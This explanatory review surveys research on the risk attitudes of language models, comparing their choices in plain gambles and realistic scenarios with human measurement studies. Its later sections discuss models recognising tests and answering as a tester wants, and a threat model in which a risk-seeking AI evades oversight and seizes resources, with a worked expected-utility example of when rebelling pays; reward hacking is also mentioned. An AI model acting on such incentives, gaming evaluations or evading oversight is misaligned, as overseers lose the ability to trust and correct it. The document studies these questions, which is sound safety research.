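### How well the measures work in people

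Researchers measure attitudes to risk mainly by asking people how willing they are to take risks, counting how often they do risky things, or observing their choices between gambles and in similar tasks. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, examined how stable 358 such measures were over time, using data from 579,114 people. Self-reports were more stable than choices in behavioural tasks, and different measures agreed poorly with one another. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives a rule of thumb that two measures of the same trait should have a correlation of at least 0.5.

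Random error explains some of the disagreement. If answers to one measure correlate at 0.55 between sessions, as in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study, and answers to another correlate at 0.85, the two measures should correlate with each other at no more than √(0.55 × 0.85) ≈ 0.68, even if they measure exactly the same trait. With a language model, researchers can average out most of this error by asking the same question many times.

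People also seem to treat different kinds of risk differently. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* describes an analysis by Frey and colleagues of 39 measures of risk taking, which found one general factor and seven narrower ones. The general factor accounted for 61% of the explained variance. Scores on it taken six months apart had a correlation of 0.85, so people appear to have a lasting attitude to risk. But choices between gambles had a narrower factor of their own, and many behavioural tasks were less reliable than the general factor.

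Charness, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk*, tested whether laboratory measures predicted the behavior of a representative panel of the Dutch population. The measures were related to people's other financial decisions in the laboratory, but not to the financial, health and employment risks they took outside it. The researchers concluded that such measures are valid in closely related settings and much less valid in distant ones. One possible reason is that people don't use the same strategy in every task. Pedroni (2017) suggests that they may construct their preferences only when a researcher asks for them.

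### Thirteen realistic scenarios

Mikaelson and colleagues wrote thirteen scenarios that each offer a choice between a sure outcome and an even chance of a better or a worse one. Six concern human affairs: a medical treatment, a pension fund, crops in a drought, a subway extension, a school curriculum and a damaged ecosystem. The other seven concern an AI system's own computing speed, energy, training data, tools, user ratings, number of users or autonomy. The researchers varied the sure outcome, as in their price lists, to find where each model switched between it and the gamble.

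A model might be cautious in a scenario because of the story or because of the numbers. To separate the two, the researchers also gave each model sixteen gambles over dollar amounts, without a story, and used its answers to predict how it would treat any plain gamble of a given size and spread. They put all the results on one scale, where 0 is the gamble's worse outcome, 1 is the better one and 0.5 is risk neutrality. A shift of −0.10 means the story lowered the gamble's value to the model by a tenth of the distance between the two outcomes.

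The table gives each model's lowest and highest position across the four plain gambles at the extremes of size and spread. The last column covers the thirteen scenarios and eight versions of the Token gamble, 21 conditions in all.

| Model | Plain gambles | Effect of adding a context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.475–0.479 | More cautious about the pension fund only |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.475–0.479 | More cautious about the pension fund only |
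| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.452–0.463 | More cautious about the pension fund only |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.431–0.478 | No reliable shift |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.413–0.463 | More cautious in nine of the thirteen scenarios |
| Kimi K3 | 0.342–0.402 | Differs from scenario to scenario |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.308–0.425 | Bolder in all 21 conditions, reliably so in fifteen |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.162–0.344 | Close to neutral in the AI scenarios |
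| Qwen3-8B | not usable | No baseline for comparison |

For the first four models, plain gambles predicted answers to the scenarios well, except for the pension fund. They would mislead a user of Llama, which looks cautious about plain gambles but was within 0.05 of neutrality in 20 of the 21 conditions. Llama's explanations suggest that it uses a default attitude to risk when a prompt doesn't specify one, but not when a scenario gives the model a purpose. Plain gambles would mislead a user of Opus 5 in the opposite direction.

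In the pension scenario, the risky fund returns either 12% or 2% a year for ten years, an average of 7%. Opus 5 and Gemini each turned it down for a guaranteed 5% in at least one reply, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 5.5%. These choices are more cautious than they look, because returns compound. After ten years, $1 in the risky fund becomes either $3.11 or $1.22. The average is $2.16, equivalent to a steady 8.0% a year. Even an investor with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility and no other wealth would turn down the risky fund only for a guaranteed return of at least 6.9%.

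The models justified their caution by pointing out that a pension fund owes fixed amounts, so a shortfall hurts more than a surplus helps. That reason is sensible and consistent with expected utility theory. But in another run with the same guaranteed 5%, Opus 5 discussed much the same considerations yet chose the risky fund.

Opus 5's largest shift, −0.44, came in the autonomy scenario. The sure option lets the AI system make a fixed number of decisions out of every 100 without human review, while the gamble gives an even chance of 80 or 10. The shift equals about 31 decisions. In one reply, Opus 5 took a guaranteed 14 over the gamble, which averages 45. It wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and distrusted a framework whose errors might trigger a safety review. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the average and took the gamble over a guaranteed 34.

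A model that simply preferred as little autonomy as possible would have chosen the gamble over a guaranteed 80, and the researchers excluded results where a model did that, so this preference alone can't explain Opus 5's answer. Still, the answer depends on how Opus 5 values autonomy, so "risk aversion" is a misleading name for it. Nobody could have predicted the answer from the model's nearly risk-neutral choices between plain gambles.

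Context affected older models more often. Across seven families, it shifted the older model's answers in 65 of 131 usable conditions and the newer model's in 43 of 141. Newer models are therefore easier to predict, but partly because they ignore details a user may want them to consider. Mikaelson and colleagues found that legal or ethical constraints in the scenarios had little effect on leading models other than Opus.

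### Why a stated threshold keeps answers stable

Mikaelson and colleagues also reworded some scenarios in which models gave up expected value. In three of them, the low outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank. Rewording these moved the certainty equivalent by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the range between the two outcomes. In three others, the low outcome was only a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips. Rewording these moved the certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24 of the range, or 15 to 24 trips if the outcomes were 0 and 100 trips. Before the rewording, models departed from expected value about equally in both groups.

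A threshold can determine which option a model chooses. Suppose a bridge closes if its repair budget falls below $40 million, and a gamble would leave either $20 million or $100 million. A model that avoids any risk of closure will take any sure budget of $40 million or more. Below that, the sure option closes the bridge too, so the model has no reason to avoid the gamble. It will switch at $40 million however the prompt describes the choice. Without the threshold, the choice depends on how bad the model judges $20 million to be, and small changes in wording can affect that judgement.

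Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest a similar explanation, that answers are stable when a scenario lets the model commit to one rule, such as protecting a threshold or maximizing expected value. Their evidence comes from only six scenarios, and some of the changes in the less stable answers were reasonable. In the crop scenario, for example, most of the change came from adding an instruction to maximize the quantity in question.

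This contrast matters for prediction because real decisions often involve thresholds, such as a legal limit or a debt that falls due. A model's certainty equivalent for a plain gamble doesn't indicate how the model will treat a threshold.

### Drones, patients and portfolios

Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios still state the odds and offer two options. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) at the University of Florida used tasks in which a model has to estimate the danger itself. Six models and 100 people steered a simulated drone through wind, assigned emergency levels to patients and managed a portfolio, and each participant rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers then estimated how boldly each one acted at every level of perceived danger, on a scale from 1 to 5, and averaged the results. This method distinguishes a model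 that fails to detect a danger from one that detects it and takes the risk anyway.

The six models ranked in the same order from cautious to bold in the medical and financial tasks. Their order in the drone task matched this poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.33, because Grok 4 went from most cautious to boldest. The other five models kept the same order in all three tasks.

Dropping the model that doesn't fit is a questionable way to show consistency, but luck is not a good explanation for the result. Five models ranked at random would come out in the same order on all three tasks about once in 14,400 attempts. Even if researchers could drop whichever of six models fitted worst, they would get a perfect match at most once in 2,400 attempts. The more practical problem is that one of the six models, Grok 4, was a complete exception. It was careful with patients but took the most risks of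 the six when flying a drone, so its caution with patients would have misled anyone choosing a model to fly one.

The drone task is also the hardest to interpret. Sun and colleagues measured caution by how often the pilot corrected its course instead of moving forward, a measure that may partly reflect skill. The pilot rated the danger only after the flight, so a bad flight could have raised the rating. None of the tasks included plain gambles, so the study can't show whether a price list would have predicted how the models ranked.

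Watching a model work may not make up for this. The same group gave experts logs of models' decisions, with the models' names hidden, and had them rank the models by riskiness. According to the University of Florida's *AI with attitude?* (2026), people often misjudge how much risk a model will take.

### What models say they prefer and what they do

Other studies compare a model's stated preferences with its later choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about general principles, using ten wordings of each question, and then gave them specific cases. They measured the gap between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often its choices followed it. On six questions about risk, the average gap was 0.466 for GPT-4.1 and 0.260 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one of the six questions, GPT-4.1 had a gap of 1, meaning it always endorsed one principle and always chose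 by the other. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions.

A model's general answers about risk can differ from its answers about specific cases without contradicting them, since someone can favour caution in general and still accept an excellent gamble. Some of the general questions also asked what people do, not what the model itself prefers. The specific cases were hypothetical too, so the study compared two kinds of answer and did not test whether the models act on either.

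A study from the UK AI Security Institute came closer to observing behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five leading models rank 72 possible donation recipients, then tested in separate conversations whether the rankings predicted what the models did. The table gives the results.

| Later behaviour | Did the model's ranking predict it? |
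|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Very well in all five models (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98) |
| Refusing to give such advice | Fairly well in all five, with more refusals for less-preferred recipients (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Slightly better work for preferred recipients in two models, the opposite in one, no clear effect in two |
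| Doing research and hacking tasks to win money for a recipient | No detectable effect in any model |

The effects on the reading questions were tiny. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for its favourites. The last row is weak evidence of no effect, since the researchers could test only ten recipients per model and might have missed a small difference. *Value Leakage* (2026) did find that models' persistence in a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive it.

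These studies of donations don't measure attitudes to risk, but their results resemble what Charness and colleagues found in people. Preferences predict behaviour that closely resembles the original question, but they predict less well as the resemblance weakens. In another example, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* used models' answers to preference questions to predict their choices in the final round of several games, when they had no future rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would end up with.

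### Imaginary payoffs and recognizable tests

Economists pay participants in their experiments so that answering carelessly costs the participants money. Nobody knows of a payoff that matters to a language model as money does to people. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that models don't need money to keep running and can't currently use it to buy themselves computing power. They argue that researchers should look for things models have real preferences about.

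Even if a model consistently ranks some outcomes highly, those outcomes may not motivate it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that a fitted ranking of outcomes correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of new choices across seven models, but that these preferences did not work as incentives. If a model will not work harder for an outcome it ranks highly, its choice between getting that outcome for sure and taking a chance on it may not reveal much either. The model may be treating the choice as a probability exercise in which the right answer is the option with the higher expected value.

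Models can also recognize a test. According to *Stated values revealed habits*, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere report that models do this more often as they become more intelligent. A choice between Tokens and a coin toss is easy to recognize as a test. The realistic scenarios are nearly as easy to recognize, since each ends by telling the model to choose Option A or Option B. A model that gives the answer it thinks a tester wants may choose differently in ordinary use.

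### Why attitudes to risk might matter for safety

Mikaelson and colleagues worry that an AI system willing to take risks might evade human oversight if it stood to gain enough, for example by seizing resources. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, consider training systems to be risk-averse about resources as a possible safeguard. A system trained this way would tend to prefer low-risk, low-reward strategies even if it turned out to have harmful goals.

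How much protection this gives depends on how strong the aversion is. Suppose a system can get one unit of resources for certain by cooperating, or a 5% chance of 1,000 units by rebelling, which has an expected value of 50 units. A system with square-root utility would still rebel, because rebelling has an expected utility of 0.05 × √1,000 ≈ 1.58, compared with 1 for cooperating. Yet a model with that utility would look very cautious in the price list. It would value the 20-Token gamble at 5, whereas Opus 5 valued it at 9.10. The system would cooperate if its utility had a low enough upper limit. For example, if no amount of resources could be worth more than ten times the first unit, rebelling would be worth at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

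The argument also depends on the harmful strategy being the risky one. A dislike of risk would not stop a system that could break a rule with little chance of anyone noticing. The trained caution would also have to carry over to situations unlike those in training, including ones with far higher stakes.

Price lists with even odds and modest sums test none of these conditions. Mikaelson and colleagues state that models' choices between such gambles may not predict what they do as agents. They have not yet tested whether the models that take more risks in their experiments are more likely to break safety rules or exploit flaws in how a task is scored (reward hacking).
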